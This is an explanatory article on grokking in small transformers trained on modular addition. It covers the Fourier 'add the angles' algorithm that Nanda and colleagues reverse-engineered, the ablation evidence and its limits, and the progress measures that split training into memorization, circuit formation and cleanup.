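# Reverse-engineered modular addition circuits and the theories of grokking

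## What grokking is, and the modular addition task

Grokking is a pattern in neural network training in which a network fits its training data early but starts to predict unseen data correctly only much later. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, in many small steps meant to reduce its errors on a fixed set of examples. Usually performance on new examples improves along with performance on the training examples, then levels off or gets worse. Engineers call the worsening overfitting and tend to stop training when they see it. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found small artificial tasks on which a network that seemed to be overfitting would reach a perfect score on new examples if training continued.

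Researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a member of the team went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left experiments running for days instead of hours. The team took the word "grok" from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who coined it to mean understanding something so completely that the observer merges with what he observes.

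Each of their tasks was a table. Take a rule that combines two symbols into a third, write out every equation, pick a share of the equations at random for training, and have a small transformer (the network design behind today's language models) fill in the rest. The rules included addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, some polynomials, and the composition of permutations of five objects. The best-known training curve comes from division modulo 97 with half the table in training. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. (Division looks harder than addition, but to a network that sees only symbols it is subtraction modulo 96 under other names, leaving zero aside: every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of one fixed number, and dividing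 powers subtracts their exponents.)

A delay of that length is an extreme case. Power and colleagues had switched off weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, to show how late generalization can begin. The wait also depends heavily on the training fraction, the share of all possible pairs that the network sees in training. On the permutation task, with 25 to 30% of the table in training, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. Final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of training fractions, whereas in most of machine learning, training on less data gives a worse network.

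Addition shows a similar pattern, with grokking only at intermediate fractions of the table. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained networks on different fractions of the addition table modulo 113. With 10 or 20%, the networks had not generalized after 40,000 passes through the data. Between 30 and 50% they grokked, and from 60% upward they generalized immediately. The size of the table also matters, because 30% of a larger table is more examples. At 30%, the network trained modulo 401 generalized immediately, while the one trained modulo 53 generalized only when the researchers made weight decay five times stronger.

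### The task

The modular addition task uses a table with p rows and p columns, where p is usually a prime. The cell in row a and column b holds (a + b) mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 = 2. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, so their table has 12,769 cells. They trained on 30% of the cells, about 3,830, and tested on the rest.

Each number enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all zero except for a 1 in that number's position. Any two such vectors are equally far apart, so 5 is no closer to 6 than to 90. Shuffling the labels of the 113 numbers consistently throughout the table would leave the network with the same problem. The network can learn the order of the numbers only from how they occur together in the training equations.

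The output is a list of 113 scores, one per candidate answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the right answer has the highest score. Training minimizes a smoother quantity, the loss. The scores are first turned into probabilities that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total of the exponentials. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer, averaged over all pairs. A network that gives every answer the same probability has an accuracy below 1% and a loss of ln 113, about 4.7. Loss can change while accuracy stays the same. It has no upper limit, and it grows when the network puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer. In the division run of Power and colleagues, the loss on unseen pairs climbed from about step 100 to step 100,000 while accuracy on them was already as low as it could get. Loss also keeps falling after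 accuracy has reached 100%, so training continues to change the weights of a network that already answers every training question correctly.

Nothing in this set-up forces a network to learn addition. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, points out that there are p to the power p² possible tables of this kind, and that the overwhelming majority have random entries and so no rule to learn. The training pairs fill in 3,830 cells and leave some 8,900 blank. Each blank cell could hold any of 113 numbers, and every way of filling them in agrees with the training data, but only one gives the addition table.

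The network also has ample room to store the answers one by one. The one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues has roughly 226,000 weights, calculated from its dimensions, or around sixty for every training pair. Power and colleagues tested whether networks could memorize by giving up to 3,000 training equations the answers of other equations, so that no simple rule could fit them all. Every network still reached 100% accuracy on the training data, including the false equations. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that a network has found the rule. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) suggest that memorization tends to come first because there may be many more sets of weights that store the training answers than sets that compute the sum. They present this as one theory, and it doesn't explain why a network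 that has memorized everything would later learn the rule.

### The path of a number through the network

Nanda and colleagues present each problem as a sequence of three symbols, "a b =", and take the answer from the position of the equals sign. In their transformer a number passes through four parts:

- The embedding is a matrix with one column of 128 numbers for each possible input, and it replaces a one-hot vector by the matching column. The network then adds another learned vector that marks the position in the sequence.
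- Attention carries information from the positions of a and b to the position of "=", and no other part moves anything between positions. Each of four attention heads computes a set of weights that add up to 1 and that themselves depend on a and b, then adds the correspondingly weighted mix of vectors to the one already at "=".
- The hidden neurons, 512 of them, each take a weighted sum of the 128 numbers now at "=" and add a constant. A neuron passes the result on if it is positive and gives zero otherwise.
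- The output matrices turn the 512 neuron values into the 113 scores. With only multiplication between neurons and scores, a single matrix of 113 rows and 512 columns describes the whole step. (A direct path also runs around the neurons, but the researchers could cut it without losing accuracy.)

Simpler networks show the same effect. Gromov's network has no attention. It joins the two one-hot vectors end to end and passes them through a single layer of hidden neurons, whose outputs are used to compute the scores.

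### Waves on the numbers 0 to p − 1

The discrete Fourier transform revealed the order in these matrices that made it possible to read an algorithm out of them. It starts from a list of p values, x_0 to x_(p−1), one for each number. The smoothest lists are waves, cos(w_k n) and sin(w_k n), where n is the number and w_k = 2πk/p is the angle per step. The frequency k is the number of full turns the wave makes as n runs from 0 to p. When k is a whole number, the wave returns to its starting value at n = p, just as modular addition wraps around from p to 0.

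For an odd p, the frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2 are enough, because a wave of frequency p − k takes the same values at whole numbers as one of frequency k, apart from a change of sign in the sine. A sine and a cosine for each frequency, plus a constant, make p lists, and every list of p values is a weighted sum of these in exactly one way. The transform finds the weights. The weight of the cosine of frequency k is 2/p times the sum of x_n cos(w_k n) over all n, the weight of the sine is the same with sin in place of cos, and the constant is the average of the list.

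Take p = 7, which has the frequencies 1, 2 and 3, and consider the list

1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22.

The list 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22 is a cosine of frequency 2, though this is hard to see from the numbers. To find how much of frequency 1 it contains, we multiply it entry by entry with cos(2πn/7), which runs 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22, 0.62, and add up the products: 1 − 0.14 + 0.20 − 0.56 − 0.56 + 0.20 − 0.14 = 0. The cosine of frequency 3, the constant and all the sines also give zero. The coefficient of the frequency 2 cosine is exactly 1, because the list is that cosine. In contrast, the list 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, which represents the number 3, has only one nonzero entry, but its transform needs all seven components. A list can therefore be sparse, with few nonzero entries, in one description and dense in the other.

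The same test works on a weight matrix. Each row of the embedding matrix is a list of p values, one for each input number. Transforming every row and combining the amounts at each frequency across all rows gives one overall size per frequency. In a matrix of random numbers, such as a network has before training, these sizes are about equal. A matrix is sparse in the Fourier basis if a few frequencies account for nearly all of the total size. Shifting a wave sideways does not affect sparsity, because a shifted wave is a weighted sum of the sine and cosine of the same frequency. For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, and only six had a non-negligible size in the trained embedding matrix of Nanda and colleagues.

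Power and colleagues had already found a hint of this. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition in two dimensions, the numbers formed a ring that could be traced in steps of 8. A wave of frequency 12 would produce this arrangement modulo 97, because 8 steps make 96/97 of a turn, which puts n + 8 almost where n was.

### Weight decay

At every step the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, changes each weight in a direction that should lower the loss. Weight decay also subtracts a small fixed proportion of each weight's current value. Nanda and colleagues set this proportion to one thousandth, so a weight halves in about 700 steps if no other updates offset the decay. Pearce and colleagues describe training as having two aims, a high probability on the right answer and small weights. Once the training loss is near zero, it has only a weak effect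 on the weights, but weight decay continues to shrink them.

Power and colleagues compared several forms of regularization, which are methods for limiting overfitting. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. Shrinking the weights toward their starting values instead of toward zero also helped, though less, and the team concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) compares three strengths of weight decay on addition modulo 97. Without weight decay, the network overfitted for a long time and generalized slowly. At strength 1, it overfitted for a while but generalized within 6,000 steps, and at strength 2 there was hardly any delay. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand small networks on a different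 toy task and found that a network learns nothing if weight decay is too strong.

Whether grokking requires weight decay is less clear. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without it or some other regularization, and they grokked more slowly with weaker decay. (The epoch counts printed next to that last claim show the opposite, which looks like a swap.) Gromov, however, obtained grokking modulo 97 with plain gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, using squared error as the loss and no regularization. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when grokking happens without weight decay, instabilities in the optimizer may have the same effect. That explanation fits optimizers that rescale their own steps, such as the one in the original division run, but not Gromov's, and he saw no comparable surge in the size of the weights. The safer reading is that weight decay makes grokking happen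 sooner and with less data. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) cites a similar finding by Manir and Rupa, that regularization and optimization affect grokking more than the network's architecture does.

### Two questions

What a network trained on modular addition computes and why it generalizes late are separate questions. Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into rotations and adds the angles. But their networks trained on 60% or more of the addition table learned the same algorithm without delay, so the algorithm alone cannot explain the delay. Several explanations based on training have been proposed, including a late switch from lazy training, in which the network's internal features stay close to where they started, to rich training, in which they change to suit the task. The delay also occurs in tasks without modular arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*,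 Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and could also remove it from the algorithmic tasks on which it was discovered.

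## The Fourier algorithm found in a one-layer transformer

Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan, Tom Lieberum, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt reverse-engineered a single trained transformer to find out what such a network computes. Lieberum had built a minimal version of the task and noticed that the numbers inside the network rose and fell in regular waves. Nanda then worked out from the weights what the waves do, and first published the result in a post in August 2022.

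The network has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it was trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. The researchers used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which together shrink every weight by one thousandth per step. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, each a single step on all the training pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs. At the end of training, the loss on unseen pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 4.7 for guessing uniformly among the 113 possible answers.

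### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda and his co-authors call what they found the Fourier multiplication algorithm. At frequency k, it represents the number a as the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/p. The network can store this angle as the pair cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), which determines the angle because the two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Reducing the sum modulo p needs no extra step, because subtracting p from a + b changes the angle by exactly k full turns and leaves the point on the circle the same.

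The embedding converts numbers to angles by table look-up, since its column for *a* only has to hold the right cosines and sines.

The next step is harder. The network has the cosine and sine of each angle separately and needs those of the sum, which two textbook identities supply. With x for the angle w_k a and y for the angle w_k b, they are:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

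Every term on the right multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b. A weight matrix can only scale its inputs and add them up, so the products have to come from the attention heads or the neurons, the network's two nonlinear parts.

The network then compares the sum with each candidate answer c, using a third identity:

cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c)

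This step multiplies only by fixed numbers, because cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) depend on the candidate c and not on the inputs. The output matrix can hold each candidate's pair in row c. The result is 1 if c is the right answer and, for a prime p, below 1 for every other candidate.

Finally, the output matrix gives each candidate c a score, which is a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over the few key frequencies that the network uses. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest score.

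### Five plus four, modulo 7

With p = 7 the whole calculation fits on a page. Take a = 5 and b = 4, so that the right answer is 2, and start with frequency 1, where each step is 2π/7 or about 51.4 degrees. The embedding gives a cosine of −0.223 and a sine of −0.975 for the number 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for the number 4. The identities combine them:

cosine of the sum = (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

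sine of the sum = (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, two steps around the circle. The angles of 5 and 4 add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn past 102.9, so the algorithm doesn't need a separate step to subtract 7.

To score the candidate c = 3, whose cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434, the network computes (−0.223)(−0.901) + (0.975)(0.434) = 0.62. The same calculation gives 1 for c = 2. The table shows all seven scores, first with frequency 1 alone and then with the other frequencies added at equal weight.

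| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The right answer has the highest score in every row. Its margin over the highest-scoring wrong answer is 0.38 with frequency 1 alone, 1.60 with two frequencies and 3.5 with all three. Frequency 1 gives high scores to the right answer's neighbours, 1 and 3. Frequency 2 orders the numbers differently around the circle, so its highest-scoring wrong answers are 5 and 6, which frequency 1 scored lowest. With all three frequencies, the waves cancel equally for every wrong answer.

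### Why the network needs several frequencies

In exact arithmetic, a single frequency would always give the right answer, but its margin over the closest wrong answers shrinks quickly as p grows. With p = 113, any single frequency spreads the 113 candidates evenly around the circle, so two wrong answers are only 1/113 of a turn from the right one. They score 0.9985 and the right answer scores 1, a margin of about 0.0015.

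A margin that small can still produce a low loss if the network multiplies all its scores by a large factor, because the loss depends on the differences between scores. For a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the correct answer's score must exceed every other score by about 15. With one frequency, this takes a factor of roughly ten thousand. The network's five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) give a margin of about 2.4 when weighted equally, so a factor of six or seven is enough. Larger factors require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes.

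Nanda and colleagues show how the frequencies complement each other. At frequency 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full cycle of 113. At frequency 35 the same candidate scores −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel when added. A candidate that is off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at these frequencies, but −0.65 at frequency 52. (The paper prints −0.56, which doesn't match its own formula.) Even so, the candidates that are off by 16 in either direction remain the strongest rivals after all five waves are added, scoring 2.59 against 5 for the right answer.

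This argument explains why the network uses more than one frequency, but not why it uses only five, since using all 56 at equal weights would give a margin of 56.5. The network also weights the five unequally, with frequencies 42 and 52 counting for about one and a half times as much as the others.

### Waves in the weights and activations

The evidence that the network works this way comes from periodic patterns throughout the network, the make-up of the output matrix, formulas fitted to single heads and neurons, and ablations. Ablations are experiments that remove or replace part of a trained network to see how its performance changes.

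The periodic patterns begin in the embedding matrix, where six frequencies have a non-negligible size. Five of them, the key frequencies, play a significant part in the rest of the network. Later in the network, the attention one head pays to the first number repeats at frequency 35 across all pairs of inputs, and the values of one neuron repeat at frequency 42. The researchers also applied a Fourier transform to each output score over the 113 × 113 grid of inputs, which describes the score as a mixture of 12,769 waves and products of waves. Only 20 of these components had a significant size. They are the four products of a sine or cosine of a with a sine or cosine of b, at each of the five key frequencies.

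Nothing in the architecture produces such a pattern, so the network almost certainly learned to represent numbers as waves. This evidence doesn't show that the network uses the waves to add, because a pattern can be present without having an effect. The sixth frequency, for example, is present in the embedding, but the later layers make little use of it.

In much research on the insides of neural networks, as here, finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments one could recover the word from the ripples, but this would not mean that the pond represents the word. The paper concludes that only interventions, in which researchers change part of a network and observe what follows, can establish that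 the network uses the information. Circles alone also do not identify the algorithm, because *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found numbers arranged in circles both in networks that add angles as described here and in networks that get the answer by a different method.

### Ten directions in the output matrix

If the network computes cos(w_k(a + b − c)) by the third identity, each column of the output matrix should be a mixture of only cosines and sines of the candidate c at the key frequencies. The five key frequencies give ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from these waves and subtracted the result from the original. The norm of the difference (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was under 0.55% of the norm of the original.

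The matrix has a rank of approximately 10, so its output depends almost entirely on ten weighted sums of its 512 inputs. Each sum corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron values. The researchers calculated these sums for every pair (a, b). According to the algorithm, the sum that belongs to cos(w_14 c) should be proportional to cos(w_14(a + b)), which equals cos(w_14 a)cos(w_14 b) − sin(w_14 a)sin(w_14 b). The two products should therefore have equal and opposite coefficients, and the measured values were 44.6 and −43.6. For the sum that belongs to sin(w_14 c), the two coefficients should be equal, and both were 44.1. Across the ten directions, a single wave in a + b explained between 93.2 and 98.2% of the variance.

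They also fitted the network's 113 × 113 × 113 final scores, more than 1.4 million in all, directly with a formula that has only five adjustable numbers, one weight for each cos(w_k(a + b − c)). The formula explained 95% of the scores' variance. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

The result about the matrix is the firmest of these because it concerns the weights themselves and so holds for any input. Apart from the small remainder and a path around the neurons that contributes little, only neuron activity in these ten directions can affect the answer. The evidence for the waves in a + b is weaker because it rests on a fit between the neurons' outputs and the formula's predictions. The fit covers every possible input, so there is no sampling error, but it is still a correlation and doesn't show how the neurons arrived at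 these values.

The fit to the final scores is the weakest evidence of how the network computes them. If a network's score for each candidate depends only on the candidate's distance from the right answer, regardless of direction, Fourier analysis guarantees that the scores are a sum of cosines of this form, however the network computed them. The cosine form is therefore not specific to this network, though its five frequencies are. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers in which attention is constant, and which add by the other method that Zhong and colleagues had described. The formula for that method explained 86% of the variance in the scores, while the formula of Nanda and his co-authors explained 98%, even though these networks do not use the algorithm it describes.

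### Where the multiplication happens

The two addition identities need products, and attention can supply them. Suppose a head gives the weight A to the first number and 1 − A to the second. (The equals sign gives itself a weight of only 0.1 to 0.4%, and removing this has no effect on performance.) If v(a) and v(b) are the vectors that the head copies from the two positions, its output is

A v(a) + (1 − A) v(b) = ½ (v(a) + v(b)) + (A − ½)(v(a) − v(b)).

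If A were always ½, the head would simply average the two vectors. In the trained network A depends on the inputs, and Nanda and colleagues found that a simple wave formula describes it:

A ≈ ½ + α (cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)) + β (sin(w_k a) − sin(w_k b)),

where α and β are fixed numbers for each head. The formula explains 98 to 99% of the variance in each head's attention weights. Because v(a) and v(b) consist of waves too, multiplying them by A − ½ produces terms such as cos(w_k a) sin(w_k b), which are the ones the identities call for.

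Only two of the four heads contribute products in this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The attention weights of the other two vary at frequency 42 in opposite directions, so when one head shifts toward the first number, the other shifts toward the second by the same amount. Since both copy nearly the same vectors, the products cancel, and the pair outputs v(a) + v(b). The researchers believe that these heads serve to amplify the embedding, and speculate that they do so because weight decay keeps the embedding weights small.

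Attention therefore multiplies waves at only two of the five key frequencies. At frequencies 14, 41 and 42, the neurons receive the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, so any product of the two has to arise in the neurons themselves. A neuron that squared its input would produce this product, because the square of cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b) contains the term 2 cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b). The neurons in this network instead set negative inputs to zero. This response is also nonlinear, but it is only roughly a square and mixes in other waves.

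The researchers fitted each neuron with a polynomial of degree 2, which is a weighted sum of sines and cosines of a and b at one frequency and of products of two of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a polynomial at a single key frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. They then grouped these neurons by frequency and examined each group's columns in the output matrix. The 44 neurons of frequency 14, for instance, feed almost exclusively into the sine and cosine of c at frequency 14. The network therefore runs five largely separate calculations in parallel, one for each frequency, and combines them only when it adds up the scores.

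Each group of neurons has inputs and outputs that share a frequency, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence because nothing in the fitting procedure would produce the match. The polynomials only approximate what each neuron does, missing up to 15% of the variance, and they leave out 79 neurons, more than a seventh of the total.

### Removing and replacing parts

Ablations test whether these descriptions capture what matters for the network's performance. The table lists the main ablations and the test loss after each.

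| Change to the trained network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Make the attention weights follow a straight line instead of a curve | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons by their fitted polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies in the neurons | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten output directions in the neurons | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
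| Remove only the ten output directions from the neurons | 5.27 |

Keeping only the key frequencies in the scores means setting all but 40 of the 12,769 Fourier components to zero. The loss fell by 70%. Removing any single key frequency raised it considerably, while removing any one of the other frequencies did no harm. Without the ten output directions the network did worse than an even guess among the 113 answers. (The same two operations on the scores, repeated during training, became the measures called restricted and excluded loss.)

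The improvements are small. At a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ the network is almost certain of every answer, and cutting that loss by 70% adds only about 1.2 to a lead that was already about 15. The improvements do show that the discarded components were doing nothing useful. The damage is much larger, with the loss rising from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, a factor of more than twenty million.

Unlike the fits, these experiments are interventions, but they intervene at different points. Editing the scores happens after the network has computed them, so it can show which components of the scores carry the answer, but it cannot distinguish between two methods that produce the same scores. Removing the ten output directions looks like an operation on the neurons, but it has the same limitation. Only the output matrix comes after the neurons, and the researchers already knew that this matrix responds to little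 besides those ten directions, so a loss near that of guessing was to be expected once they were removed.

The two experiments that replace part of the network with a formula come closer to testing the mechanism. The attention weights pass through a curve that maps any value to between 0 and 1, and the wave formula for A is accurate only if the network uses a nearly straight piece of that curve. Nanda and his co-authors replaced the curve with the best-fitting straight line, and the loss fell slightly, which confirms that the heads do not depend on the curvature. Replacing 433 neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3%, so whatever else those neurons compute is dispensable, at least while the other 79 neurons are unchanged.

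Millière and Buckner point out a general weakness of ablation. Networks tend to spread information over many neurons, and each neuron helps store several things, so switching off a neuron disturbs more than the function under study. They prefer interventions that edit a chosen piece of information wherever it is stored. Ablating frequencies and directions comes closer to this, because it removes a wave from all the neurons or scores at once.

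### Other networks

The researchers trained four more networks with the same design and different random starting weights. All four learned the same algorithm but with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. This is expected because multiplying all the numbers by the same non-zero factor modulo 113 preserves the addition table and only rearranges the frequencies, so no non-zero frequency suits the task better than another. Removing the key frequencies from these networks raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it from about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ to about 0.6 × 10⁻⁷.

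Chan extended the checks to networks with two layers, networks trained modulo 53 or 109, and networks trained on 40 to 90% of the table. The paper concludes that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalizes uses some variation of the algorithm. However, the cosine formula fits some of them less closely. It explained 84 to 92% of the variance in the scores of the two-layer networks, and 64% in the network trained on 80% of the table, which has only two key frequencies.

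Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay matched the Fourier algorithm less closely. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training to reduce overfitting. The embedding matrices of these networks were not sparse in the Fourier basis. At the mildest dropout setting, the networks had eight or nine key frequencies, and the cosine formula explained 71 to 74% of the variance. Nanda and his co-authors suspect that dropout forces a network to store things redundantly and that these networks had not trained for long enough.

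### What "fully" left out

The paper's summary states that the authors "fully reverse engineer the algorithm", and later papers have described the result similarly. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which applied the approach to other mathematical operations, refers to strong evidence for a completely understandable algorithm. In June 2026, *The Discrete-Log Clock*, on how transformers learn multiplication modulo 113, still described the algorithm for addition as fully reverse-engineered.

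The analysis does not describe 79 of the neurons. It also leaves out the direct path around the neurons, although cutting that path nearly quadruples the loss, to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. Nanda and colleagues justify this omission on the grounds that the loss was tiny to begin with. By comparison, switching off the attention heads raises the loss to 24.3. The network still answers correctly without the missing parts, so leaving them out matters little for understanding what it computes.

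A more serious gap is in the account of the neurons. The researchers described the neurons' inputs and outputs, and showed that the output matrix turns those outputs into the right scores. They did not explain how 512 neurons that only set negative values to zero turn waves in a and b into clean waves in a + b. The polynomials summarize the result of that step. Yip and colleagues call the neuron layer the last black box in these networks. They judge an explanation by how much work it takes to verify. Anyone can find out what a layer does by running it on all p² inputs, without understanding it. If an explanation captures the mechanism, it should be possible to guarantee roughly what the layer produces from its weights alone, without trying every input. By this standard, the original analysis does not explain the neurons, because its account of them relies on running all the inputs. Yip and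 colleagues later provided an explanation that passes the test, though for the networks with constant attention.

Evidence from fits and ablations can mislead, as research on a closely related problem showed. Addition modulo p is the simplest example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Other groups include the ways of rearranging five objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that networks learn all group operations by one general method, which uses matrices in place of sines and cosines. As with addition, the evidence was that scores correlated with the predicted formula and that, in ablations, the proposed circuit accounted for most of the performance. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) found that most of this evidence fits a different circuit equally well. That circuit is built on cosets, the equal-sized blocks that a smaller group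 divides a larger one into. The paper found no sign that the layer supposed to multiply the matrices does so, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1.

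## Progress measures derived from the algorithm

Reverse engineering explained what the finished network computes, but not what happened during the thousands of epochs when its accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. To find out, Nanda and colleagues needed quantities that they could calculate at any point in training and that changed while accuracy barely did. The idea that such quantities exist came from work on another artificial problem.

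### Hidden progress on parities

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parities. Each input is a string of n bits, written as +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The k positions are the same for every input, and the network has to find them. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. The task is hard because a guess with two of the three positions right agrees with the answer exactly half the time, the same as a guess with none right. With almost every network design, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly.

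Barak and colleagues found several results that don't fit a random search, in which the weights wander until they happen to reach a solution. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any other single try, but in a million trials no network finished much earlier than the typical time. Runs with the same starting weights took similar times even when trained on different random examples. The number of steps also grew only as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, whereas the chance that random weights land near a solution shrinks exponentially with n.

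Their own explanation starts from the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Take a single neuron that adds up all n bits with equal weights and outputs the total if it is positive. This neuron cannot compute the parity, but its gradient is larger at the k relevant positions than at the others, by an amount of order n^(−(k−1)/2). Training therefore keeps strengthening the right weights slightly more than the wrong ones, long before the output is useful. The team proved that this leads to a solution for some simplified networks and training schemes, but not for every setting where they observed it.

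The researchers called a quantity a progress measure if it depends only on the current state of training and predicts the remaining training time. One example is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. It grew gradually during the plateau, and it behaved differently in a network trained on random answers. Most of the networks in the study received fresh examples at every step, so they had nothing to memorize. Networks trained with weight decay on a small fixed training set grokked.

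### Four measures for modular addition

In Nanda and colleagues' adapted definition, a progress measure must change before the jump in performance, vary more smoothly than performance does, and be causally linked to the jump. Barak's team had derived their measure from a theory of the gradient, whereas Nanda's team derived theirs from the circuit in the trained network. Two of their four measures are ablations from the previous section, repeated throughout training.

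To calculate the restricted loss at a given epoch, they run that epoch's network on all 12,769 pairs and, as in the ablations, apply a Fourier transform to each candidate's scores over the grid of inputs. They keep the constant and the 20 components that make up cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) at the five key frequencies, set everything else to zero, transform back and compute the loss. The restricted loss is low only if the waves at these frequencies give the right answers without the rest of the network's output.

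The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. This measure relies on memorized answers having no particular frequency. Storing the answer to one pair means producing a spike in one cell of the grid of input pairs, and a spike contains all the frequency components in roughly equal amounts. Removing 20 of the 12,769 components therefore removes only about 0.16% of it. A network that has only memorized should keep its low training loss, while the loss of a network that relies on the Fourier algorithm should rise.

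The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly a total is divided, and economists use it for income inequality. It is the average absolute difference between two entries of a list, divided by twice the average entry. The researchers apply it to the sizes of the Fourier components of the embedding matrix and of the matrix that maps neurons to scores. If all 56 frequencies were equal in size, the coefficient would be 0. If five were equal and the rest were zero, it would be 0.91. In networks that generalized after training on 40 to 90% of the table, the embedding matrix had a coefficient between 0.62 and 0.80. With mild dropout it was about 0.2.

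The last measure is the sum of all squared weights. Weight decay alone would halve it about every 350 epochs, so its departure from that rate shows how strongly the gradient updates counteract the decay.

### Three stages of one training run

On the network trained modulo 113, the measures divide the run into three stages, which Nanda and colleagues call memorization, circuit formation and cleanup.

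| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen pairs | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls with the training loss | rises | levels off |
| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

Training loss and excluded loss fall together over the first 1,400 epochs, so the network is fitting the training pairs without the frequencies it later depends on.

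Over the next 8,000 epochs the training loss and the loss on unseen pairs stay flat, but other measures show that the network is still changing. The excluded loss rises, so the network's performance on the training pairs depends more and more on the key frequencies. The restricted loss begins to fall, so those frequencies are also becoming better at giving the right answer. The sum of squared weights declines as well, and the researchers infer that weight decay is driving the change.

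The loss on unseen pairs falls sharply only after epoch 9,400. The sum of squared weights also drops steeply then, and the two matrices quickly become sparser in the Fourier basis. Little changes after epoch 14,000.

The jump comes this late because the network's score for each candidate answer adds up contributions from the memorizing weights and the Fourier circuit. On a training pair, both favour the correct answer. On an unseen pair, the memorizing weights add scores unrelated to the correct answer, and the circuit has to outweigh them. Suppose the circuit gives the correct answer a lead of 5 while the memorizing weights raise some wrong answer by 8. The network then answers wrongly and with confidence, which keeps the loss high. If the lead grows to 7 while the interference shrinks to 4, the answer becomes correct. Both quantities can change gradually, but accuracy jumps if most pairs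 become correct at about the same time.

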